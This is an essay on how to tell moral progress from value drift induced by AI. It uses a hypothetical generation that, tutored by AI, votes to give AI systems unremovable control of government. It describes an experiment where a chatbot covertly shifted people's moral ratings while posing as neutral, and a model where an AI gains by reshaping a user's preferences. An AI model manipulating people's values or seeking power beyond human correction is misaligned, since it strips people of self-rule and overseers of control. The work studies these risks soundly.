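# Telling moral progress from induced value drift across generations

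## What moral progress and induced drift mean

Values change from one generation to the next, and the people who hold the new values usually think them an improvement. Sometimes they are right. Most people now believe that those who turned against slavery saw something their ancestors had missed. In other cases, a school system, a state or a technology has changed people's values, and would have changed them in the same way whether or not the new values were better. Philosophers and historians have long had trouble telling the two kinds of change apart. AI gives the problem a new form, because AI systems that teach and inform people can also shape the judgement those people use to decide how far to trust AI.

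An invented example, the handover case, illustrates the difficulty. Mira grows up in the 2040s. An AI tutor teaches her to read and later teaches her history and civics. AI systems write most of the news she sees and summarise the rest, and she tries out her first political opinions on an AI assistant before she tries them on anyone else. At thirty she votes, along with most people her age, to give AI systems final authority over government. The AI systems will set the budget, make the laws and appoint the judges, and no human body will be able to overrule them. When a friend asks why, she says that human rule meant corruption and short-sightedness, and that insisting on a human at the top is a prejudice, like insisting on a man or a nobleman. Her grandmother would have been appalled by the vote. She would have said that people should govern themselves even if they do it badly, and that a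 people that cannot dismiss its rulers is not free.

The grandmother belongs to the earlier generation, whose values formed before AI shaped the culture, and Mira belongs to the later generation, whose values formed afterwards. Mira would sound much the same whether her generation had seen through an old prejudice or had learned to approve of AI government from AI systems that would have taught it to approve in any case.

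The case is less far-fetched than it looks. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39. In it, 41% said they would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions, while 49% would oppose it. These numbers deserve some suspicion because the Heartland Institute, a think tank, sponsored the survey, and the question, as printed, began with the statement that many Americans are unhappy with how well their government works. The survey also cannot show a gap between generations, since it included nobody over 39, and even its youngest respondents mostly grew up before chatbots were common.

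### Values and beliefs about the facts

The 41% may have the same values as their grandparents. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute thinks many of them believe existing institutions are so broken that AI could hardly do worse. Young Americans' views of socialism may have a similar explanation. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 68% of respondents aged 18 to 34 viewed socialism positively or neutrally, compared with 47% for capitalism. One commentator quoted there attributed this more to a wish to disrupt the status quo than to any idea of how socialism works. Someone who supports AI government for this kind of reason has a low opinion of present governments but can still hold quite traditional ideas about what a government is for.

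Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, uses an example to distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which would give her a false belief but leave her values unchanged. Or it might pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Her values would then have changed even though she knew what lived in the forest.

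We can find out which has happened by holding the facts fixed. Suppose Mira and her grandmother agreed on every factual question about AI government, including how honest it would be and how well people would live under it. If the grandmother would then vote yes, they only ever disagreed about the facts. If she would still vote no, because self-rule matters to her apart from its results, they differ in values. A false belief can do as much harm as a bad value, but the remedy for it is better information. A change in beliefs that leaves values unchanged is neither moral progress nor value drift.

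Philosophers disagree about how much moral disagreement would survive this exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes two positions. Moral objectivists think that at least one side in a typical moral disagreement has made a factual or logical mistake. Relativists think that societies often differ in their basic moral frameworks, and that they can disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

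### Progress, drift and induced drift

Moral progress is a change in a population's values that makes them better, by a standard that whoever claims progress has to state. Philosophers also use broader and narrower definitions. In *Moral progress*, a survey of the field, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) describe a broad conception on which any morally desirable change counts, even one that involves no change of heart. For instance, murder in Europe has declined sharply since about 1450, and the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest that this is largely because early modern states got better at keeping the peace. Buchanan and Powell prefer a narrow conception, on which an improvement counts only if people brought it about by exercising or improving their moral powers, such as moral reasoning. On this conception, a tyrant's death from cancer isn't moral progress, even if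 it is a good thing. Defining progress as a change in values also excludes the tyrant's death, but it leaves open how people came by the better values.

Value drift is a change in a population's values that is not explained by the new values being better. It can be random, as when a fashion catches on, or steered. Induced drift is caused by an identifiable influence that would have caused it whether or not the new values were better.

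In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) produced something very like this in individuals. They had 53 young people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to argue for leniency if the participant had rated the act above five, and for strictness if below five. Among the 26 people it pushed toward strictness on at least one act, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. Its arguments for leniency lowered the average from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

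The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people are asked a second time. The comparison ratings were stable, but they averaged about 5.4, so their stability does little to rule out this explanation. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. The experiment illustrates the definition either way, because the chatbot would have tried to raise the low ratings even if they had been correct.

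Every value has causes, so finding a cause does not establish drift. Parents teach their children not to hit, and this does not make the children's dislike of violence any less justified. The test for an influence is whether it would have promoted the opposite value if that value had been better.

A change in values can also be both progress and induced drift, because "progress" describes where the values end up and "drift" describes why they changed. For example, a chatbot that pushes everyone toward the middle will push some people toward a better view. Anyone judging the handover case therefore has to find out both how the later generation came to approve and whether what it approves of is good.

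### How people came by a value, and whether it is a good one

A value can be tested by how people came to hold it (a process test) or by whether it is a good one (a content test). The alignment researcher Nora Ammann develops an account of the process side in her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She starts from the claim that human values are malleable, and argues that AI developers have to make sure their systems neither change people's values illegitimately nor block legitimate change. For her, legitimacy depends on how the change came about, as when political philosophers call a government legitimate because of how it took office and not because its policies are wise.

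Ammann explains the idea with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring at first, but he suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system, the kind of software that picks the next video, shows Finley many videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz.

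All three end up with the same love of jazz, so a test that looks only at their final values could not tell them apart. But Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's does not. Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have quit at any point. The cult's methods took that ability away from Elsa, even if she chose the first few meetings freely. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company built the recommender mainly to make money, and such platforms can exploit habits that people find hard to notice or break. Ammann regards her criterion as a starting point and says it does not settle every case.

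Mira looks more like Finley than like Elsa, because nobody drugged her and she could always have closed the app. But Daniel, Elsa and Finley were adults with their own tastes and habits before jazz came along, whereas Mira was a small child when her AI tutor started work. Small children do not direct how their first values form, whoever brings them up. Ammann still wants to test her account on parenting and education, and the handover case belongs with these. The ability to correct course is the part of her criterion that carries over best. For Mira, it would mean being able, once grown, to step back from what she had learned and change her mind.

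### What "better" can mean

A content test needs a standard, and philosophers disagree about what kind of thing the standard could be.

Moral realists believe that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or feels. On this view, progress means getting closer to those truths, and an entire generation can be wrong about AI government even if it is happy with the result. Sauer and colleagues discuss Michael Huemer's argument for realism, which is that realists can explain why so many societies have recently moved in the same liberal direction and their opponents cannot. His critics reply that liberal values spread because they offer people safety and help societies cooperate, whether or not the values are true. This matters for Mira's case because a value's wide spread is much weaker evidence that it is true if values can spread for reasons unrelated to their truth.

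Others tie value to idealized reflection, meaning the views people would reach with full information, sound reasoning and enough time. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, uses "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. It was once his best guess, but he now doubts that it can provide the authoritative standard people hope for, partly because it may be circular and may not give a determinate answer. If the view is right, the later generation has made progress when its values are closer to those idealized people would have.

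In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that our ancestors invented morality rather than discovering moral truths. He sees it as a kind of social technology that extends people's limited sympathy for one another so that groups can live well together. On his view, a society makes progress when it changes its moral practices to overcome its problems. On a page of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, a research institute, he describes this as "progress from, rather than progress to". The handover could count as progress in this sense if it ended corruption. But a society can also get rid of a problem by ceasing to mind it, and the loss of self-rule might stop being a problem in this way. Kitcher's account has some protection against this, because he wants people to identify and solve moral problems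 in conversations that represent everyone affected, including future generations.

For a relativist, moral judgements are true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. Each generation then seems to be right by its own code, so the shift from one code to the next is change but not progress. Relativists can reply that a society can progress by accepting what its existing values already implied, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the end of American slavery. Mira makes this kind of argument when she compares human rule to rule by noblemen. The argument depends on the two generations sharing a code, and relativists don't agree on how to draw the boundaries of a group. In *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, Sodoma (2019) goes further, building on the philosopher David Velleman to argue that some forms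 of relativism contain their own standard of progress.

What we can conclude from a test depends on which of these views we accept. Suppose we could establish that Mira's generation would still approve of the handover after ideal reflection. A realist would count this as evidence, perhaps strong evidence, that the handover was right, but ideally careful people could still be mistaken. For an idealizing subjectivist it would settle the question, because on that view values are right because ideal reflection supports them. The results of process tests also depend on how we define progress. If Mira's generation never exercised its moral powers, then on Buchanan and Powell's definition there was no moral progress, whatever the merits of the handover. Someone who defines progress by the values people end up with would treat the same finding only as evidence about whether there was progress.

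### Good and bad processes, good and bad results

Process and result can come apart in either direction.

| | Better values | Worse values |
|---|---|---|
| Good process | A man who believes in equal rights reads the arguments against slavery, sees that his own belief condemns it, and becomes an abolitionist. | A citizens' assembly hears every side, deliberates for a year without pressure, and concludes that the suffering of animals does not matter. |
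| Bad process | A state broadcaster that would air any line the ministry chose wears down its audience's prejudice against interracial marriage. | The same broadcaster, under another minister, teaches its audience to despise a minority. |

The broadcaster that reduces prejudice is the uncomfortable case because its audience gains better values through an influence that would have promoted worse ones just as strongly. Ammann accepts that a standard of legitimacy will sometimes rule out good outcomes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. She thinks it is worth giving up such outcomes, because abandoning legitimacy risks much worse.

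If someone proves that AI tutors induced Mira's approval, her approval stops being a reason to think the handover is good, but it does not become a reason to think it is bad. Her grandmother would still need to support her objection with an argument about self-rule and answer Mira's comparison with noblemen.

A good process does not guarantee better values either. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) reviewed the main arguments that moral reasoning causes moral progress and found that the available evidence did not support their assumptions. The table also depends on verdicts about slavery, animals and prejudice that most readers will share. Sauer and colleagues note that many theorists of progress begin from agreed examples like these, and that critics accuse these theorists of building the opinions of their own time and place into the standard. There is no agreed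 verdict on the handover, so anyone judging it has to rely more on tests, and five are worth considering.

1. To test for responsiveness to reasons, ask whether people would have kept their old values if the arguments and evidence for the new ones had been bad.
2. To test for endorsement under idealized reflection, ask whether people with full information, sound reasoning and enough time would hold the new values.
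3. To test whether the new values survive contact with alternatives, see whether people keep them after meeting serious rivals and the people who live by them.
4. To test for reversibility, check whether people could still abandon the new values, and undo what they had built on them, if they came to think them mistaken.
5. To test by comparison, find people who grew up without AI and see whether they arrive at the same values.

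## Why neither generation's own verdict settles the matter

Asking Mira's generation is the simplest way to judge the handover, but it can't settle the matter, because their approval is what is in question. They have lived with AI systems all their lives, have heard the arguments, and can look back on their grandparents' objections much as we look back on objections to votes for women. But if AI tutors induced their approval, asking Mira whether she still approves will only produce the induced answer again.

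Mira could instead argue that values have been getting better for centuries, so the latest ones are probably the best so far.

### Why the past seems to lead up to the present

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has written about how to make ethical decisions that will still look good after much moral progress. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that our record of apparent progress is weak evidence of real progress, because we would see such a record even if values had wandered at random. He illustrated this with a graph of several random walks, or paths made of random steps, that plotted each path's distance over time from the point where it eventually ended. All of the paths seemed to be heading for their end points.

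In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel simplifies a culture to 26 values, such as how much it cares about racial equality or sexual purity, each represented by a number between -1 and +1. If the values are independent and each moves up or down at random every decade, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then the root-mean-square distance between the old set of values and the new one after *n* decades is 0.05 × √(26*n*). The distance grows with the square root of time because random steps partly cancel out.

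| Time before the present | Typical distance from present values |
|---|---|
| 400 years | 1.61 |
| 100 years | 0.81 |
| 10 years | 0.25 |

The values of this culture changed with no preferred direction at any step, but a historian looking back would find four centuries of movement toward the values of her own day. She might even conclude that progress was speeding up, since half of the gap closed in the last hundred years. A historian writing a century earlier would have found the same pattern leading up to her own values and seen the following century as a decline. Four hundred years from now, the typical distance from today's values will again be 1.61.

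So Mira would see history as leading up to her generation whether or not its values were an improvement. Her view of history therefore can't help us decide whether they were.

Kokotajlo worries that the forces that change values may not favour what is good, though he doesn't think values change at random. In a toy model he admits to making up on the spot, some ideas spread because they sound good and feel good to believe. Others spread because they help people solve practical problems, live happily or raise children. If growing wealth weakened the practical pressures, ideas that sound good would do better than before. Some of these ideas would be improvements, and he gives acceptance of gay people as a possible example. But the same process could later spread bad ideas that sound just as good. The claim that human rule is a prejudice sounds good, and it could have spread for that reason.

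Karnofsky answers in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that by "moral progress" he means the changes that the reader considers improvements, not whatever comes later. The reader may consider them improvements because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. Someone can conclude that the growing acceptance of homosexuality is an improvement without believing that history improves in general. Karnofsky also cares what he himself would think after more learning and reflection, and doesn't plan to defer to his future self regardless of what happens to him. His standard is closer to the test of idealized reflection than to a poll of Mira's generation.

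This answer distinguishes progress from a random walk, but it leaves open whose endorsement should count. Mira considers the handover an improvement and can give reasons, while her grandmother can apply Karnofsky's definition just as carefully and conclude that it isn't one.

Perhaps some kinds of change are easier to recognise as progress than others. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong notes that most of the clear cases involve people starting to treat well a group they had treated badly. He thinks nearly everyone in history would have agreed that a slave would be better off free, if nobody else lost by it. Other values have changed without any obvious improvement. Our ancestors might be appalled by how rarely we see our second cousins and how meekly we let courts defend our honour. Armstrong sees no reason to think we have found the right balance on such matters and they had not, and he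 expects the future to bring both kinds of change.

One critic objected that some defenders of slavery valued the racial hierarchy for its own sake, so abolition also overrode something people valued. The handover is hard to classify even if we accept Armstrong's distinction. If Mira is right about corruption, the handover will benefit nearly everyone. But it also takes power away from the people it is supposed to benefit, and she and her grandmother disagree about whether that is a loss.

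### Why the earlier generation should not have a veto

The grandmother has one clear advantage as a judge. Her values formed before there were AI tutors, so no AI tutor can have induced her objection. But this does not make her reliable, because schools, newspapers and perhaps a church shaped her values, and some of them would have taught her the same things whether or not those things were right.

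An earlier generation's veto would also have blocked changes that most people now regard as progress. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) uses the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. Only 11% of respondents in 1973 said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all, compared with 62% in 2021. The adults of 1973 would probably have vetoed this change if they could.

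It is also unclear why the grandmother's generation should hold the veto. Her own grandmother would have rejected some of her values. If every generation could veto the next one's changes, values would stay as the first generation with a veto left them.

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether a gap in values between generations should count against AI. Descendants have always had different values from their ancestors, he argues, and ours would differ from us even without AI. He thinks much of what people fear about AI, that strange descendants will hold power and won't share our values, is what they would fear about any distant future if they pictured it clearly. He has also warned that modern cultures may be drifting in ways that damage them, partly because there are now fewer distinct cultures and less pressure to weed out the ones that work badly. But he regards this as a general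 problem with cultural change, not one that began with AI.

Hanson is right that AI can't be responsible for all of the difference between Mira's values and her grandmother's. Some of it would have arisen anyway, so a comparison with people raised without AI would be useful. But the fact that values have always drifted doesn't show that drift is acceptable. Some past drift was probably for the worse, and most of it left the next generation free to change its mind, which the handover might not do.

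AI could also change how influences add up. The grandmother grew up among parents, teachers and newspapers that disagreed. Suppose a hundred independent influences each push one of her values by one unit in a random direction. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical net effect is ten units, the square root of a hundred. If all hundred instead repeat one AI system's output, they push in the same direction and the net effect is a hundred units. In this example the AI system moves values ten times as far without being more persuasive than what it replaced. The difference would be smaller if children learned from many AI systems that disagreed, so how much AI changes Hanson's picture depends partly on how similar the systems are.

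### A model in which preferences change

Letting either generation judge the change in values has a precise counterpart in AI research. Developers usually train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences and assume those preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if preferences change and the AI system can change them.

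Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- the situations the world can be in
- the mental states a person can be in
- the actions open to the AI system
- a rule for how each action changes the situation and the person's mental state
- a set of scores for each mental state, which gives the value of every action as the person in that state sees it

One version of a person can give an action a high score and another version can give the same action a low score, so someone has to decide which version's scores to use.

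In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step, which can be thought of as a day, whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he keeps or returns to his original views.

The original Bob gives a day of doing nothing +10 and a day of conspiracy theories -100, even on days when he would be a conspiracy theorist and enjoy them. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives the theories +100 and doing nothing -100. If Bob starts with his original views, the totals over three days are as follows.

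| Whose scores count | Never show him the theories | Always show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | -300 |
| Bob as he is each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

If we judge each day by the preferences Bob has that day, the first day of conspiracy theories scores −100, because he hasn't changed yet, and the second and third days score 100 each. The total is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Over only two days, the totals would be 0 and 20, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives the higher total only if we count three days or more.

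Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and a change that cannot be undone. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, this rule favours making the change over a long enough period. This is worrying for the handover, because such a rule would count the grandmother's objection once and then add the approval of Mira, her children and everyone after them. A handover that lasted long enough would pass if it left people sufficiently satisfied, whatever the cause of their satisfaction.

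To defend the rule by saying that Bob gains more than he loses if the scores are right, we must assume that we can measure both versions of him on one scale. The rule also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could make a larger objection for a longer period, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Judging by final preferences ignores the early objection altogether. Even over a single day, this rule recommends showing Bob the theories, because afterwards he will rate that day 100, while beforehand he would have rated a day of doing nothing only 10. Asking only Mira's generation about the handover has the same flaw.

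An AI system that judges by Bob's initial preferences will leave him alone. That seems right, but it happens only because Bob started out with sensible views. If the system had first met him when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he somehow recovered his original views, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically asking Bob for his preferences again might not end it, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may ask to remain one. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If the grandmother's generation had AI systems enforce its values permanently, those systems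 could hold later generations to its mistakes in the same way.

Judging by people's initial preferences does not guarantee that they keep them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

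### Other ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find flaws in every one. Four of the rules are meant to limit the AI system's influence or to find a better judge.

- The system could use the preferences that a person would have had by each point without AI. This allows for change, but it gives up on AI helping people to improve on the course they would have taken anyway. It would also still push Derek into poetry.
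- The system could satisfy people's present preferences, but only in ways that leave those preferences to develop as they would have without AI. In most of the paper's examples, the system then has to do nothing.
- The system could look only one step ahead, so that it has no reason to invest in changing anyone. But some harmful influence pays off at once. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click today and costs the reader's trust later.
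- The system could treat one set of preferences as the correct one, such as the set a person would have after idealized reflection. This works if we choose the right set, but choosing it was the original problem.

The last rule, unanimity, allows an AI system to follow a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In symbols, *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(policy) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(doing nothing) for every reachable θ, where θ is a set of preferences and *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score under those preferences. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it could not improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

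This rule protects every version of Bob from being worse off than he would have been without the system. But the original Bob would always prefer to be left alone, so the system has to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues expect that doing nothing will be the only policy that satisfies the rule "in many domains", though they don't estimate how many.

Carroll and colleagues list what the rule recommends in five worked examples, and it departs from the default of inaction in only one. In the exception, a man called Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI system makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. Carroll and colleagues designed the examples to bring out conflicts between preferences, so we can't infer from them how often the rule would recommend inaction to a real AI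 system.

They suggest that their model could be extended from one person to a whole society, but they don't carry this out. Extended this way, the unanimity rule would forbid the handover, because people can come to hold the grandmother's view and she would prefer no handover. But it would also have forbidden the abolition of slavery, because people could come to hold a slaveholder's view. The rule lets the most hostile preferences anyone could acquire block a change, even if the wisest judge doesn't share them.

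### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues use a second story with exactly the same numbers to argue that even a cleverer rule would not get all these cases right.

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being nudged at -100 and being left alone at +10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic. She then rates being nudged at +100 and being left alone at -100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

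Diana's case and Bob's are mathematically identical. Yet many people who think the AI system should leave Bob alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana, or will at least be much less sure that the trainer should leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that nudging her is clearly right, since overriding what she wants when she is tired may be paternalistic. But if the right answers do differ, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right.

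Carroll and colleagues accept that the numbers give an incomplete description. One could argue that a better model would include the important things that are missing, but they doubt that AI developers could in practice collect everything that matters and express it as scores.

This is the paper's most useful result for the handover. Mira would tell her generation's story as Diana's, in which people resisted a change that was good for them and were later glad of it. Her grandmother would tell it as Bob's. They could agree on how strongly each generation approves or disapproves and still not know which story was true. They would need to know how the approval came about, or whether the thing approved of is good.

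### Whether history has a direction

An apparent trend toward the present is weak evidence, even if it seems more impartial than either generation's verdict, because a random walk can produce one too. This doesn't rule out real trends, and Schwitzgebel proposes a way to look for them.

He compares the random walk with what he calls the Arc of History Theory, the view that cultures tend to move toward better values, slowly and with setbacks. Suppose the correct value for racial equality is +0.8. On this theory, cultures near that value should tend to stay there, and cultures that start at -0.6 should tend to move toward it, perhaps by way of -0.4, -0.1, -0.2 and +0.2. Across many cultures and centuries, societies should tend to move toward certain values and stay there, and changes should run mostly in one direction. If values wander at random, no value should be hard to leave, and changes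 in one culture should often run opposite to changes in another.

Nobody has yet carried out the survey he outlines, and he thinks it would be difficult to do well. One of his readers also pointed out that a random walk can have momentum, so that a value that has started to move one way becomes more likely to keep going. Without momentum, a value that has just risen has a one in sixteen chance of rising in all of the next four decades. If each change had a nine in ten chance of continuing in the same direction, that chance would be about two in three. A culture could then liberalise for fifty years because of an early accident, and look as though it were being drawn toward the truth.

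Schwitzgebel had allowed for this, which is why he prefers to compare cultures. Momentum can carry one culture a long way in one direction, but it doesn't explain why separate cultures would move the same way. This reply works only if the cultures are separate. Countries that trade with, conquer and copy one another can share a trend that began by chance in one of them. If the same few AI systems taught children everywhere, agreement between countries about AI government would be even weaker evidence.

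Even a trend shared by separate cultures can be something other than moral progress. Schwitzgebel cited the philosopher François Kammerer's suggestion that capitalism might impose a direction on history without making it better. Another reader suggested that larger cooperating groups outcompete smaller ones, which is close to what Huemer's critics say about the spread of liberal values. AI government could spread between countries in the same way if it made them richer or stronger, regardless of its effect on self-rule.

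In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to enable AI systems to learn from historical changes in values. They trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time, and used a questionnaire to measure the models' values on 19 dimensions. In one task, an AI system sees the values of each century in turn and gets a higher score the closer its own values come to those of later centuries.

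Qiu and colleagues wanted to keep AI systems from entrenching the moral blind spots of the present, but their scoring treats whatever came later as progress. They describe their approach as value-neutral because they make no assumption about which direction progress takes, but this also means that the approach cannot distinguish progress from drift. If someone added Mira's century to the series, an AI system would score higher for predicting her approval of the handover, regardless of how she came to approve of it.

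The evidence about past values is also thin. The texts are almost entirely in English, and Qiu and colleagues report that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. The method that scored highest for anticipating later values, with 31.7 out of 45, simply adopted each century's values in turn. With the same training technique, methods that projected past changes forward scored at most 31.3. Projection did better with a different technique. Qiu and colleagues call all of these results exploratory.

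Projections of moral attitudes can easily fail. Ghenis asked GPT-4o, a language model whose training data ended in October 2023, to predict Americans' answers to the 2024 General Social Survey. Acceptance of same-sex relations had risen from 13% in 1990 to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69%, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was 55%. Acceptance had fallen among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and had dropped from 79% to 69% among respondents aged 18 to 29. Support for abortion rights rose over the same period, so Americans had not become more conservative on every issue.

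Ghenis thinks the fall may be temporary. The survey had moved partly online, where people may answer sensitive questions more frankly, and 2024 was a polarised election year. The decline also covers only three years, compared with nearly five decades of increase. He may be right, but a random walk with momentum would also produce long rises and sudden reversals, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the trend was heading towards a particular endpoint.

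Ghenis proposes using forecasts of what people will value to help decide which values AI systems should serve, but he accepts that predicting those values doesn't give them authority. Even if the grandmother had known decades in advance how Mira would vote, she would still have had to work out whether Mira was right.

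## Testing whether the change responded to reasons

To judge whether the approval of Mira's generation has any value as evidence, we can first ask whether her generation would have rejected AI government if the arguments and evidence for it had been bad.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a test of this kind to decide when people are morally responsible for their actions. They ask whether the same process that led to an action would have led to a different one if there had been good reason to act differently. For example, on a rainy day, a woman might take an umbrella because of the forecast, and a man might take one because he has a compulsion to carry umbrellas. If the forecast had been for sun, only the woman would have left hers at home.

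Fischer and Ravizza separate recognising a reason, which they call receptivity, from acting on it, which they call reactivity. A smoker who knows why she should stop but keeps smoking is receptive without being reactive. A test of values needs mainly receptivity. Fischer and Ravizza also require receptivity to follow a pattern other people can understand. If Mira would withdraw her approval on learning that AI judges had jailed a hundred innocent people, but not on learning that they had jailed a thousand, it would be hard to believe that she was weighing evidence at all.

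When we apply the test to values, a value is responsive to reasons if the process that produced it would have produced a different one had the reasons been different. Basic moral truths, if there are any, probably couldn't have been different, so it makes little sense to ask what people would have thought of cruelty if cruelty had been fine. But we can vary the facts and the quality of the arguments. We can suppose that AI governments lied to their citizens, or that the comparison between human rule and rule by noblemen was obviously flawed, and ask whether Mira's generation would still have approved.

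### A generation that never changed its mind

Fischer and Ravizza meant their test for individuals, such as Daniel, who used to find jazz boring and then came to love it. Mira never held her grandmother's view. She and nearly everyone her age learned the new one as children, while most of the older generation kept the old one until they died. The population's values changed although hardly any individual's did, so there is no moment of conversion to examine.

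One repair is a transmission test, which examines how the value reached the later generation. A child who reads in a textbook that the earth goes round the sun can't check it, but the people who wrote the textbook would have written something else if astronomers had found something else, so her belief responds to reasons through them. Mira's approval could respond to reasons in the same way, provided that her tutors, or the people who built them, would have taught her something different if the case for AI government had been weak.

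The other repair, which we can call the retention test, is to ignore how Mira acquired the value and find out whether she would now give it up for good reasons. Its advantage is that Mira is alive and we can talk to her. She says that human rule meant corruption, so we can show her evidence that AI government is corrupt too and see whether her support weakens. If she switches to arguing from efficiency, and then to something else when that argument fails, her approval probably never rested on any of these reasons.

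The retention test is harder to run on moral reasons, because people weigh such reasons using values they already have. The grandmother's objection, that a people that cannot dismiss its rulers is not free, matters only to someone who cares about that kind of freedom. Mira could listen to it, find it unconvincing, and sincerely report that she had considered the other side. A fairer test would start from something she accepts. She thinks rule by noblemen was wrong, and one thing wrong with it was that nobody could vote the noblemen out. Nobody can vote the AI systems out either. She may have a good answer, but if she can't see why this is a problem for her comparison, that counts against her.

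The two tests can give different results. Someone who grew up in a strict sect may think its teachings through at forty and keep some of them for good reasons. Those teachings fail the transmission test but pass the retention test, and most of us would say they are now properly hers. Proof of one-sided tutoring therefore wouldn't discredit the handover vote if Mira's generation had since examined their approval, though this helps only if serious objections reach them.

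### Running the same influence in the opposite direction

An experimenter can reverse an influence and see whether it works equally well, even though nobody can rerun Mira's childhood with different reasons. If tutors who argue for human government win as many supporters for it as Mira's tutors won for AI government, the tutoring works regardless of which side has the better case, so its success is not evidence for either side.

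The Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues comes close to this check, because one chatbot argued for leniency on some acts and for strictness on others, often with the same participant. It was instructed to argue for strictness by bringing up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties that come with a role, and for leniency by bringing up the pressure of the situation, missing information and the chance of putting things right. It had to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. Each conversation lasted five minutes, and 47 of the 53 participants rated the acts again two weeks later.

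The chatbot moved ratings in both directions, but more than twice as far toward strictness, both right after the conversations and two weeks later. This doesn't show that the arguments for strictness were better, because each participant's first rating determined the direction of the push. The chatbot pushed people toward strictness on an act only if they had started out lenient about it.

Because of that rule, the chatbot also pushed nearly every rating toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues therefore compared the acts the chatbot had argued about with acts that participants had rated but not discussed, which they split by high and low first ratings. Immediately after the conversations, only ratings of the discussed acts had changed significantly, so the immediate effect looks real. The lasting effect is less certain. By the two-week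 follow-up, high ratings of the undiscussed acts had also fallen, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the discussed and undiscussed acts had narrowed, so part of the fall in the discussed acts' ratings would probably have happened without the chatbot.

The neutral conversations covered topics such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. No participant spent five minutes discussing one of the acts with a chatbot that wasn't pushing a view. Someone who sees little wrong with a manager promoting his relative may, just by talking about it, think of the colleagues the manager passed over. Some of the change could therefore be people responding to reasons they had overlooked.

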